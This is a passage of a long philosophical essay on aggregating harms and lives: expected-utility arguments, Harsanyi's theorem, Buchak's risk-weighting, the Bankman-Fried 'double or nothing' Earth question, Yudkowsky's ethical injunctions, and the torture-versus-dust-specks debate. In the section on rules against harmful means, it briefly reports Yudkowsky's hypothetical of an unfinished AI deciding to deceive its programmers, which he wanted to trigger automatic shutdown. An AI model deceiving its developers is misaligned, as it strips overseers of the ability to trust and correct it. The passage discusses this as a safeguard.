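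Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against their lost wedding album. If they were indifferent between the two, they would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it, but they may well not. Such a person might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes that they never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This policy protects them from every money pump for completeness, and he shows that, given some assumptions, it never requires them to act against a preference.

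Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against this person either. Someone might have the same kind of gap in their preferences between a certain rescue and a slightly larger gamble. If so, the theorem doesn't give them a utility function to maximise, and it doesn't imply that they should take the gamble.

### Asking the people in danger

The case for valuing lives in proportion to their number therefore needs another basis. One argument is that each life is worth the same however many others there are. In *On expected utility, part 2* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives further arguments that deal directly with risk. He defends choosing a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over saving one for certain, even though the rescuer will almost certainly save nobody.

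One of his arguments works well for Yudkowsky's example. Suppose an urn contains ten balls, and the gamble saves all 500 people unless the rescuer draws ball 10. It surely makes no difference to Bob, one of the 500, whether he dies if ball 1 is drawn or if ball 10 is drawn, because the two are equally likely. So the rescuer can change Bob's unlucky ball from 10 to 1. If the rescuer shares out the unlucky balls equally, 50 people die and 450 live whichever ball is drawn. The gamble now saves 450 people for certain, which is better than saving 400, and nobody's chance of living has changed.

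A cube-root valuer will object to the first swap. Saving Bob on ball 10 means one survivor there instead of none, which they value much more than a 500th survivor on ball 1. The argument shows that they value something other than anybody's chance of survival, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

Carlsmith also asks what the people in danger would want. If the rescuers pick the 400 at random, each of the 500 has an 80% chance of living under the certain rescue and a 90% chance under the gamble, so all of them should want the gamble. Carlsmith wonders what someone who refuses the gamble is doing, and why they call it helping people.

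If everybody knows who the 400 are, the 500 people no longer agree, because the 400 would each lose a 10% chance of living while the other 100 would each gain a 90% chance. Carlsmith doubts that knowing the names should matter. If it did, everyone would have a reason to pay to keep the rescuer from finding them out.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had turned a similar thought into a theorem in 1955. It has three premises:

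- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The moral ranking of those lotteries satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they are equally good, and if some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is better.

It follows that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

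*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ.

Counting lives also requires assuming that survival is worth the same to everyone and that everyone has the same weight. If living counts as 1 and dying as 0, *W* is the number of survivors, and its expected value is 450 under the gamble and 400 under the sure option. The gamble is still better by this measure when everyone knows who the 400 are, because together they lose 400 × 0.1 = 40 expected lives, while the other 100 people gain 100 × 0.9 = 90.

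This is a much better argument for Yudkowsky's rule than the money pump, because it rules out the cube root. Its weak point is the assumption that the moral ranking satisfies independence, which Peter Diamond, one of the economists behind the wilderness survey, attacked in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of medicine for two equally sick patients, and a doctor can either give it to one of them directly or toss a coin. One patient survives in either case, so a sum of utilities rates the two methods equally, but many people think the coin toss is fairer and therefore better. Fairness may therefore matter in addition to the total, but this gives little support for choosing the certain rescue of 400.

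Nesov raises a problem for the premise about unanimity in *Circular Altruism vs. Personal Preference* (2009). Suppose an uncomfortable test can detect a rare disease that is fatal if undetected. Everyone would rather skip the test if their chance of having the disease is below 0.0001%, and the actual chance is half that. In a population of 6 billion, about 3,000 people will die if they all skip it, which seems a horrible thing to choose. But if everyone takes the test for the sake of the others, they all go through a test that each of them would have preferred to skip.

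On Harsanyi's premises, skipping the test is better. Nesov asks whether people might reasonably give life more weight relative to comfort for others than they do for themselves. Someone who does will sometimes override what everyone wants for themselves. This conflict doesn't arise in the choice between the 400 and the 500, because everyone wants the larger chance of living, and that option also saves more people on average.

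### Caring about risk itself

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects independence more directly. In her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person can care about how an option's outcomes are spread out, as well as about how good each one is and how likely. For an option with two possible outcomes, her formula is

worse value + *r*(*p*) × (better value − worse value),

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's *r*(*p*) is lower than *p*, so they give more weight to the worse outcome.

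Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² who values lives in proportion to their number still prefers the gamble, because 0.9² × 500 = 405. A person with *r*(*p*) = *p*³ values it at 364.5 and takes the certain rescue. Buchak's formula also allows the usual Allais choices. For example, a person might value money in proportion to its amount and give a 33/34 chance a weight of 0.85, a 34% chance a weight of 0.20 and a 33% chance a weight of 0.19. They would prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, which is worth $22,950 to them. They would also prefer a 33% chance of $27,000, worth $5,130, to a 34% chance of $24,000, worth $4,800.

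One of Carlsmith's arguments starts from bets with good odds. Someone might prefer a coin toss that saves five people on heads to saving one for certain, and a coin toss that saves fifteen on heads to saving five for certain. They should then prefer two tosses that save fifteen if both land heads to saving one for certain. Adding more tosses in this way leads to long shots with large payoffs. But the argument mostly persuades people who already accept every step. A person with *r*(*p*) = *p*², for example, would reject the step from five to fifteen, because they value a coin toss for fifteen only as much as saving 3.75 people for certain.

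His question about what the people in danger want is harder to answer on Buchak's view. Even a very cautious person prefers a 90% chance of living to an 80% chance, because *r*(0.9) is greater than *r*(0.8). Caution makes sense with one's own savings, but it's difficult to see who benefits when a cautious rescuer saves 400 people picked at random, since all 500 would have preferred the 90% chance.

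A more ordinary reason for caution is that the stated probabilities may be wrong. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that in a real emergency nobody can be sure that a 1% chance is 1%, while a person who expects to save one life for certain usually has a clear reason to think so. If the true chance in Yudkowsky's example were below 80%, the gamble would save fewer than 400 people on average. So a rescuer who distrusts the figure of 90% can refuse the gamble and still accept multiplication. Carlsmith admits that his cases are highly stylised, and that hesitation about real ones sometimes reflects something important. He adds that expected utility only makes a person's choices consistent and does not determine what a win is worth.

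### Double or nothing with the Earth

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen put a much harder case to Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and among the largest donors to effective altruism. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen asks whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

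Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises that number will always play again.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 13% | 8 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | About 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

Under this rule, playing another round is always better than stopping, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

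Just before the question, Bankman-Fried had said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He then checked that the two Earths would not interact, since people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He also asked how anyone could know that the odds were real, but set that doubt aside and accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that he would gamble the world into nonexistence, he replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence". He never said yes, although Tsipursky (2022), writing in Fortune after FTX collapsed that November, describes him as quite willing to play repeatedly.

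The case for taking the bet depends on value being exactly proportional to numbers far more than the choice between 400 and 500 does. Someone who values *n* Earths at *n* to the power 0.97 is close to indifferent, and at any lower power they refuse. Buchak's cautious chooser with *r*(*p*) = *p*² also refuses, because the bet is worth 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 Earths to them, less than the one they already have.

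Valuing rescues in proportion to the lives saved doesn't commit anyone to the bet either. Everyone alive would vote against it, because they face a 49% chance of death and gain nothing from a second Earth full of other people. A person who accepts the bet must also believe that creating people is as good as saving them. Bankman-Fried more or less believed this, having agreed with Cowen earlier in the interview that it is easier to "grow utils" by adding people than to save them.

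The same odds look different in a rescue. Suppose 1,024 people are drowning, and a rescuer can save one of them, picked at random. Ten rounds of double or nothing would instead give a 0.119% chance of saving them all. Each person's chance of living would rise from 0.098% to 0.119%, so all of them should want the rescuer to play, even though the rescuer will almost certainly save nobody. The game also has a natural end, since nobody is left to save after the tenth win.

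FTX's collapse made the exchange notorious. Cowen returned to it in March 2024 on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2022) had presented Bankman-Fried on its podcast as a positive example, and added a note to the transcript withdrawing its endorsement. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, criticises Bankman-Fried's belief that altruists should take such bets, but does not want people to stop taking calculated risks, using probabilities or pursuing ambitious goals because of him. That seems right. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and his answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about why he committed it.

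### Rules against harmful means

Yudkowsky had already tried to stop his readers from using expected value to justify fraud. His October 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* starts from the idea that people run on "corrupted hardware". Evolution may have given humans a tendency to believe sincerely that they should seize power for everyone's good, because ancestors who believed this benefited. If so, a person's conviction that cheating would help others is poor evidence that it would. He proposes the paradoxical-sounding rule that, for the good of the tribe, nobody should cheat to seize power, even for the good of the tribe.

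He then considers a thought experiment in which pushing one person in front of a train is the only way to save five. He imagines replying that a human can never be certain enough of those facts, but admits that this would be a dodge, because the world can force such choices on people. He keeps to the ordinary prohibitions, but he thinks they are justified by the consequences of following them as rules rather than right in themselves.

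Suppose people who are convinced that a fraud would save 1,000 lives are right one time in twenty. The rest of the time, they do harm equivalent to 200 deaths. The average result is 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 200 = −140 lives. A person who multiplies correctly will therefore adopt a rule against fraud and keep to it even when they calculate that a particular fraud would save lives.

*Ethical Injunctions*, from the same month, adds that some acts usually go well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that a clever person could include both dangers in the calculation and still rob the bank if the answer was favourable. He objects that the same unreliable mind would do the new calculation. He has also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for more lenient rules.

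He would accept a finished, well-designed AI sacrificing one person to save five, because he thinks corruption by power is a human adaptation that would not appear in the AI's code on its own. But if an unfinished AI decided that it ought to deceive its programmers, he would want it to shut down automatically, without a chance to reconsider. He wrote this before anyone had built such a system, and his confidence in the finished AI depends entirely on the assumption that it is well designed.

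Yudkowsky isn't sure that any of these rules is absolute. During the Second World War, saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme, killing eighteen people. A watchman had caught the saboteurs on board and let them stay because they said they were escaping the Gestapo, and they decided not to warn him. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but can't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs.

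This leaves his rules without a clear boundary, so someone who badly wants an exception can always compare themselves to the saboteurs. The rules are clearest about stealing for a good cause, the kind of case that later did the most damage. In 2008 he gave stealing from banks to fund altruistic projects as an example of something he doesn't do, and the same rule applies to stealing from the customers of an exchange.

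## The case for torture over dust specks

In *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, posted on 30 October 2007, Yudkowsky asks readers which of two outcomes they would prefer, given that neither will happen to them. In the first, one person is horribly tortured for 50 years, without hope or rest. In the second, 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye, which irritates it for a fraction of a second, barely long enough to notice. The question is about which outcome is worse, and Yudkowsky's rules would still stop him from torturing anyone just because a calculation favoured it.

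Yudkowsky didn't state outright in the post that the specks have no further effects, but he explained in the comments that he had meant to rule out such effects. This matters because if even one speck in a hundred billion caused a fatal car crash, far more people would die than have ever lived, and hardly anyone would choose the specks. Without side effects, the question is whether tiny harms to different people can add up to something worse than a terrible harm to one.

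### How large 3^^^3 is

The arrows are a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each extra arrow means repeating the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, which is a tower of three threes.
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

A tower of four threes equals 3 to the power of 7.6 trillion, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. Yudkowsky estimates that these would fit on 100 square kilometres of paper. With five threes, the digit count is itself trillions of digits long, and the full tower has more than 7.6 trillion further levels.

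In *Circular Altruism*, Yudkowsky uses a googolplex of people instead. A googolplex is 10^(10^100), which is between a tower of four threes and a tower of five, so it is negligible next to 3^^^3, but he thinks it is large enough.

### The first answers

Yudkowsky wrote that the answer was obvious but didn't say what it was, because he expected other people to find a different answer obvious. Most of the commenters chose the specks, and one would have chosen them even if the alternative were only a kick in the groin.

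After 26 comments, Hanson wrote that the answer was obviously torture, all else being equal, and that he was fairly sure Yudkowsky agreed. Yudkowsky later confirmed that he did and attributed the other answer mainly to scope insensitivity. Hanson found it disturbing that the two of them seemed to be in a minority, but took some comfort in thinking that they knew decision theory better than most. Another commenter retorted that expertise in moral philosophy might also be relevant.

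Several people said a speck was so trivial that it rounded down to zero. Yudkowsky asked whether they would pay a penny to spare all 3^^^3 people. Some said they would, which is hard to explain if the specks count for nothing, though one of them only wanted to avoid responsibility for unforeseen side effects. Another said the decision wasn't worth the effort.

Five years later, a survey of LessWrong readers included the question:

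| Answer in 2012 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dust specks | 435 | 36.8% |
| Torture | 261 | 22.1% |
| Not sure | 225 | 19.0% |
| Didn't understand the question | 22 | 1.9% |
| No answer | 240 | 20.3% |

Among survey respondents who picked a side, 62% chose the specks. A reader who broke down the results by moral theory found that 41% of consequentialists (people who judge acts only by their outcomes) chose the specks, compared with 67% of deontologists, who believe in duties that don't depend on outcomes. There were only 36 deontologists, so their figure is rough. Respondents were self-selected, but the results do show that many people who knew Yudkowsky's writing and shared his focus on outcomes still rejected his conclusion.

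### Adding up the specks

The simplest argument for torture has four premises:

1. One speck is bad, however slightly.
2. Each speck is as bad as it would be if nobody else got one.
3. Fifty years of torture is as bad as some finite number of specks, *k*.
4. 3^^^3 is greater than *k*.

Together, these make the specks worse. The second premise is the independence that Yudkowsky relied on for saving lives, now applied to harms.

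A LessWrong comment, *How bad is the torture option?*, tries to estimate *k*. It assumes that people have ten perceptions a second and that a moment of the worst torture is 2^19, or 524,288, times as bad as a speck. The comment counts about 1.5 billion moments of torture in 50 years, but ten a second would make nearly 16 billion. Correcting this makes the torture as bad as roughly 8 quadrillion specks, or one speck for each person on a million Earths.

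The commenter acknowledges that the assumptions are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of a googol without affecting the comparison. The argument depends on the torture being finitely bad. The commenter argues that it must be, because a brain can hold only so much discomfort at once and have only so many perceptions in 50 years. This is a reasonable argument that the amount of pain is finite, but someone could accept it and still deny that any number of specks would be as bad as the torture.

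Many commenters replied that harms don't add up linearly. Yudkowsky answered that the curve would have to be almost flat. Even if the total badness grew only as the base-3 logarithm of the number of specks, so that tripling the specks added just one unit, the total for 3^^^3 specks would be a tower of threes one level shorter than 3^^^3, which is still unimaginably large. To avoid the conclusion this way, the total must have a ceiling, however many specks there are.

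The total badness of the specks could have a ceiling. If the first speck counts as 1, the next as 1/2, the next as 1/4 and so on, no number of specks adds up to more than 2. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the badness of one person's irritated eye would then depend on what was happening to other people's eyes in distant galaxies. This objection is strong if the sum is meant to measure how bad the specks are for the people who get them. It has less force against someone who thinks the badness of a whole outcome is more than the sum of what each person feels.

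One commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a 2011 discussion of the post, found a way to compare the outcomes without adding anything. Suppose that people start with different amounts of pain, that each speck raises a person's pain by one level, and that torture raises it by as many levels as there are specks. The commenter used a trillion levels, but four are enough to see how it works:

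| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan | Erin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain beforehand | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Specks for everyone but Alice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Torture for Alice | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Either way, one person ends up at each level from 0 to 4. The outcomes differ only in who is at which level, so anyone who thinks it doesn't matter who suffers should think they are equally bad. With a trillion levels, giving specks to a trillion people would be as bad as torturing one person, and giving specks to two trillion would be as bad as torturing two.

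Another reader objected that nothing guarantees such a neat spread of pain, and would still prefer the specks if everybody started at zero. The commenter replied that a population of 3^^^3 would contain people at every level. That is fair, but the table shows only final levels, and someone may also care how much each person loses. Torture takes Alice from 0 to 4, while no speck moves anybody by more than one level.

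A commenter on the original post argued for torture by imagining the same choice repeated 10^17 times over the next 50 years. Choosing specks every time would put about 63 million specks a second into each person's eyes, blinding all 3^^^3 people for 50 years. Choosing torture every time would mean torturing 10^17 people. For each person spared torture, 3^^^3 / 10^17 people would go blind, and few people would blind even everyone on Earth to save one person from torture.

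Yudkowsky thinks that if an action is wrong when repeated, each instance is usually wrong too. But the instances here differ, because a speck is barely noticeable in a clean eye but not in one already full of dust. The repeated case is a good reason to stop choosing specks at some point, but a weaker reason not to choose them once.

### From torture to specks in small steps

In *Circular Altruism*, Yudkowsky argues for torture without putting a number on any pain. He first compares torturing one person for 50 years with torturing a googol people for 50 years minus one second. He assumes that everyone would choose to have the one person tortured, and says he gives up on anybody who wouldn't. Next, he compares torturing a googol people with torturing a googol squared people for very slightly less time. At each step, the discomfort shrinks a little and the number of victims grows by a factor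 of a googol. The final comparison is between some people getting two dust specks each and a googol times as many people getting one speck each.

The argument needs only two premises:

1. Each step makes things worse.
2. "Worse than" is transitive, so a series of changes for the worse ends in something worse.

Someone who accepts every step but still prefers the specks at the end has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compares this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, which may be fun but doesn't get the driver anywhere.

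Fifty years is about 1.58 billion seconds. Shortening the torture to a single second therefore takes about 1.58 billion steps, and the number of victims grows to

(10^100)^1,580,000,000 ≈ 10^(1.6 × 10^11).

This is far less than a tower of four threes, which is about 10^(3.6 × 10^12) and is itself vastly less than 3^^^3. But a second of torture is still much worse than a speck, and shortening it doesn't turn it into a speck. One reader doubts that a millisecond of torture makes sense, because so little can happen in a brain in that time. The chain therefore also needs steps that make the pain less intense. There is plenty of room for them, since about 35 billion more steps, each multiplying the number of victims by a googol, would only bring the total to a tower of four threes.

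Norcross (1997) had used a similar sequence ten years earlier in *Comparing Harms*. He imagines a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches, which will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. He argues against the principle that one premature death is worse than any number of such headaches. He starts from a mild ankle sprain, which is worse than one headache but surely not worse than billions. Likewise, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and enough people suffering some severe mutilation would be worse than one death. By transitivity, enough headaches are worse than one death.

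A person can block this argument by finding a harm so bad that no number of lesser harms outweighs it. Norcross thinks death is the most likely candidate, but he asks whether anyone can really believe that one death would be worse than severely mutilating every sentient being in the universe. He considers a break further down the sequence even less plausible. His steps are larger than Yudkowsky's, but they are easier to imagine, since people can picture a sprained ankle next to a broken one, while nobody has a clear idea of how 50 years of torture differs from 50 years minus a second.

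The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used the same kind of sequence to argue instead that "better than" isn't transitive. As Norcross describes their argument, pains form a continuum on which a series of definite changes for the worse can add up to a change for the better. They could therefore accept every step from torture to specks and still prefer the specks. The sequence shows only that people can't consistently accept all the steps, transitivity and the judgement that the specks are better. Deciding which of these to give up takes a further argument.

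Norcross illustrates a problem with giving up transitivity. The driver of a runaway three-car trolley can send it down one of three tracks. One track leads to one death, another to a million broken legs and the third to ten billion mild headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Doing nothing sends one car down each track and is worst of all, but whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better. On the view that people should always choose the best available outcome, the driver then has no permissible choice.

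Bentham's Bulldog makes the chain the main argument in the 2026 post. The example starts with one person boiled in water at 200 degrees, presumably Fahrenheit. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees would be worse still. Repeating this step eventually leads to an enormous number of people in only mildly uncomfortable water.

The blogger also has a reply to anyone who thinks the chain breaks at a particular intensity of pain. The blogger starts with a ten-minute pain just above that intensity and shortens it by a second at a time, with 100,000 times as many victims at each step. This ends with a very large number of one-second pains at the original intensity. The blogger then makes each pain very slightly milder but has it last ten minutes again. That surely makes things worse, since a tiny reduction in intensity hardly compensates for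 600 times the duration. This last change also takes the pain below the supposed break, so anyone who still wants to block the chain must say that one of these changes doesn't make things worse.

None of these chains needs anything like 3^^^3 people:

| Chain | Change at each step | Victims multiplied by | Steps | Victims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture from 50 years to one second | One second less | 10^100 | 1.58 billion | 10^(1.6 × 10^11) |
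| Water from 200 to 110 degrees | 0.01 degrees cooler | 100 | 9,000 | 10^18,000 |
| Pain from ten minutes to one second | One second less | 100,000 | 599 | 10^2,995 |

(The blogger doesn't say when the water stops being painful, so 110 degrees is only an illustration.)

The post also argues for transitivity. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and none of them affects the others. Then we can show that having A and B is both better and worse than having B and C. If we match A with B and B with C, the first pair is better in both comparisons. If we match B with B and A with C, the second pair is equal in one comparison and better in the other. So anyone who gives up transitivity must also give up the idea that two separate improvements make things better overall. This is a better argument than the money pump, which the post also uses, because it doesn't depend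 on how people trade.

Each step from torture to specks is a real reduction in pain, even if the pain lessens only "imperceptibly", as the blogger puts it, so the extra victims have to make up for each reduction. Norcross discusses a similar case, the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man wired to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000. The man receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, and he can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings. At 1,000 he is in such agony that he would return all $10 million to get back to 0. Norcross points out that the man isn't screaming at 0 and is screaming at 1,000, so at least some of the steps must change how he feels, even if he can't tell which.

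That seems almost undeniable near the top of the chain, where 50 years of torture is shortened by a second. It is less clear around the point where unbearable pain becomes bearable. One reader with experience of chronic pain thought that a day of it was different in kind from a minute. Another answered that the steps could be smaller and the number of victims could grow faster. Smaller steps would make a break in the chain harder to locate, but they don't rule one out.

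### A tiny chance of torture for everyone

Commenting on Yudkowsky's post, the economist James Miller asked what people would choose for themselves:

- (a) a speck of dust in the eye;
- (b) an extra chance of 1 in 3^^^3 of 50 years' torture;
- (c) a blink, just long enough to keep the speck out.

Most people would rather blink than get a speck in the eye, so (c) is better than (a). But someone with their eyes closed is very slightly easier to kidnap, so blinking surely raises their chance of being captured and tortured by a sadist by more than 1 in 3^^^3. That makes (b) better than (c), and therefore better than (a).

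If all 3^^^3 people face this choice, a lottery that picks one of them for torture gives each person exactly the chance in (b). Everybody would prefer the lottery to a speck, so it is hard to see on whose behalf an outsider would choose the specks. As with the gamble to save 500 people, the argument is weaker once everyone knows who the victim is, because that person then has an overwhelming reason to want the specks.

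Readers have objected that blinking might not increase the danger at all, but almost any ordinary action could replace it in the example. Anyone who prefers (a) to (b) must also be willing to accept a speck to avoid risks far smaller than those they take whenever they leave the house.

Another commenter asked readers to imagine living their lives 3^^^3 times, with either an extra speck in each life or 50 years of torture in one of them. The commenter expected no one to choose the torture, but at least two people did. In this version, the torture is certain and the same person bears all the harm, so someone who still chooses the specks can't be objecting to sacrificing one individual for the comfort of others. They must think the torture outweighs the specks even within a single, extremely long existence.

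Norcross (1998) had made a less exotic version of the argument in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, arguing that most people are already committed to denying that one death is worse than any number of day-long moderate headaches. They think it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have the headache. By transitivity, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

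The risks would kill five people on average, and the chance that they would kill nobody is below 1%, so the claim about one death is easy to accept. The comparison with headaches is more doubtful, because some people would put up with a day's headache to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. It would be more convincing if the risk were one in a billion and applied to five billion people. The expected number of deaths would be the same, but far fewer people would think that avoiding so small a risk was worth a headache.

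Everyday policies involve similar trades. Norcross mentions speed limits, which sometimes seem worth raising even though a few more people will die so that many journeys can be slightly more convenient. Cowen, borrowing from Norcross, asked whether one person's tortured death could be worth shortening billions of people's headaches by one second, but declined to give a straight answer. In Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006), his co-blogger said yes, because people keep using electricity although they know that some coal miners will die horribly.

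These examples show that people accept a few deaths for widespread benefits, but only weakly support the case for torture. Electricity keeps people warm and hospitals running, which is worth much more than a second's relief from a headache. Miners also take the job for pay, whereas the torture victim gets nothing.

Bentham's Bulldog credits the philosopher Michael Huemer with another argument from risk. Suppose somebody can either keep everyone on Earth from painfully stubbing a toe or prevent one torture with a probability of 1 in *N*, where *N* is unimaginably large. Saving the toes seems much better. Imagine the same choice in each of *N* separate galaxies. What happens in one galaxy has no effect on the others, so if saving the toes is better in each, it should be better in all of them together. Saving the toes everywhere means giving up *N* chances of 1 in *N*, which would have prevented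 one torture on average.

The trade might not have prevented any torture, because there is a 37% chance that all *N* attempts would fail. With ten times as many galaxies, that chance drops to about 1 in 22,000, so the trade almost certainly prevents at least one torture in exchange for a vast number of stubbed toes. To reject this argument, somebody must either ignore the stubbed toes in a single galaxy for the sake of a practically non-existent risk of torture, or say that the right choice there depends on how many other galaxies face the same choice. The second option isn't absurd, since officials who set safety rules for a whole country can reasonably worry about risks that each driver ignores. But their rules affect the whole country, while a choice in one galaxy affects nothing in the others.

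### How far to trust the conviction that specks are better

None of these arguments makes the conclusion feel right, and Yudkowsky didn't expect them to. He compares the indignation of people who chose the specks to the anger found in research on "sacred values", when people are asked to trade something like a human life for money. He also tells a story, which he admits he can't source, about a government agency that received a report recommending a life-saving project as cost-effective. The agency rejected the report, saying that nobody can put a price on life, and didn't carry out the project.

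The critic Émile Torres cited Yudkowsky's answer and said that most philosophers would vehemently object to it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied that this was misleading because it left out the arguments, and named Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson as philosophers who agree with Yudkowsky about the specks without being utilitarians. The complaint about how Torres presented the case is fair, but three examples don't show what most philosophers think.

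The blogger also argues that people should trust general principles over judgements about single cases. If intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that applies to 100 cases will seem wrong in about ten of them. One apparent counterexample is therefore weak evidence against it. But a false principle can also seem right in most cases. Some people are also much more than 90% sure that no number of dust specks is worse than 50 years of torture, and the argument gives them a reason to be less sure but doesn't establish how much less.

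Scope insensitivity gives those who choose torture a more specific reason to distrust the intuition that the specks are better. A person who tries to picture 3^^^3 specks probably imagines a few hundred people rubbing their eyes, and a few hundred specks are better than torture. The same bias can't easily explain why people accept that each step in the chain makes things worse, because underrating the extra victims would make each step look less bad than it is.

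Few readers can imagine 50 years of torture either, and if they could, many might be even more certain that they should choose the specks. This doesn't justify that choice for anyone who accepts that some finite number of specks would be as bad as the torture, because any plausible correction for underestimating the torture is smaller than the correction for underestimating 3^^^3. But a person who denies that any such number exists isn't making a mistake about its size. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the original discussion that this view was defensible, although he thought that a tiny amount of badness multiplied by 3^^^3 should become as incomprehensibly large as the number itself.

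## Ways of refusing to add up small harms

The case for torture starts from the claim that one speck is bad, however slightly. One LessWrong reader doubted this, arguing that drinking ten litres of water in an hour would kill someone, but that doesn't make each sip slightly harmful. Similarly, a million specks might be agony for one person even though a single speck does nothing. The reader may be right, but Yudkowsky only needs some very small harm, such as a stubbed toe. Most people who choose the specks over torture would probably choose the stubbed toes too, so their disagreement must be with a later premise.

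### Harms that never combine

Some philosophers deny that harms to different people can be added up. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, writes that the discomfort of many people with minor headaches "does not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". By the same reasoning, 3^^^3 specks do not add up to a harm larger than the torture, because each person gets only one speck and the torture victim is far worse off than any of them.

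A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's 2026 post compares small harms to low-frequency radio waves, a trillion of which can't displace an electron, though a single gamma ray can. But enough radio waves carry more energy than the gamma ray, and we can't learn from physics whether badness is more like energy or more like the power to displace an electron.

Taurek's view is hardest to accept when the harms are equal. The philosopher Otsuka explains that Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or a larger group, so that everyone has the same chance of being saved. If the group has 1,000 people, tossing the coin results in 500.5 deaths on average, while choosing to save the group results in one death.

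Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that equal concern for each person is why more people should count for more. He also pointed to Taurek's further conclusion that a bystander has no duty to save one person's life rather than another's arm, because the arm's owner would have no such duty. Taurek rejects the obvious reply that the owner would lose an arm in the rescue and the bystander would lose nothing.

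The philosopher Frances Kamm argues for saving the larger number of people without adding anything up. Suppose that saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Bob. Saving Bob and Carol is better than saving Bob alone, so it must also be better than saving Ann. Taurek can avoid this conclusion only by denying that saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Bob. The argument doesn't require comparing a small harm with a large one, so someone can accept it and still choose the specks.

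A recent draft, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, argues that the moral importance of what happens to different people never sums. It borrows an example from a posthumously published paper by Taurek. Usain Bolt is a much better sprinter than either of two ordinary runners, but it makes no sense to ask whether their combined sprinting ability exceeds his. The draft argues that the importance of what happens to someone, like their curiosity or surprise, depends on their point of view in complicated ways, and that curiosity and surprise don't sum across people either.

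This analogy seems to rule out adding up even one person's harms over time. Nobody adds a person's curiosity on Monday to their curiosity on Tuesday, but ten days of headaches are clearly worse for someone than one day. The draft also concedes that a thousand deaths can seem disastrous when a single death does not, which suggests that the deaths do add up.

### Counting only comparable harms

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room. Jones is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him now would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

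Unlike Taurek, Scanlon allows that numbers can matter when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Kamm similarly holds that some gains are too small to affect a decision when others have much more at stake. If a rescuer can either save one dying person or save another and also cure someone's sore throat, the rescuer shouldn't choose the second option because of the sore throat.

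This position is known as limited aggregation. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed it into a rule that he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out in five steps, which in simpler words are:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the rescuer can't satisfy them together.
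3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

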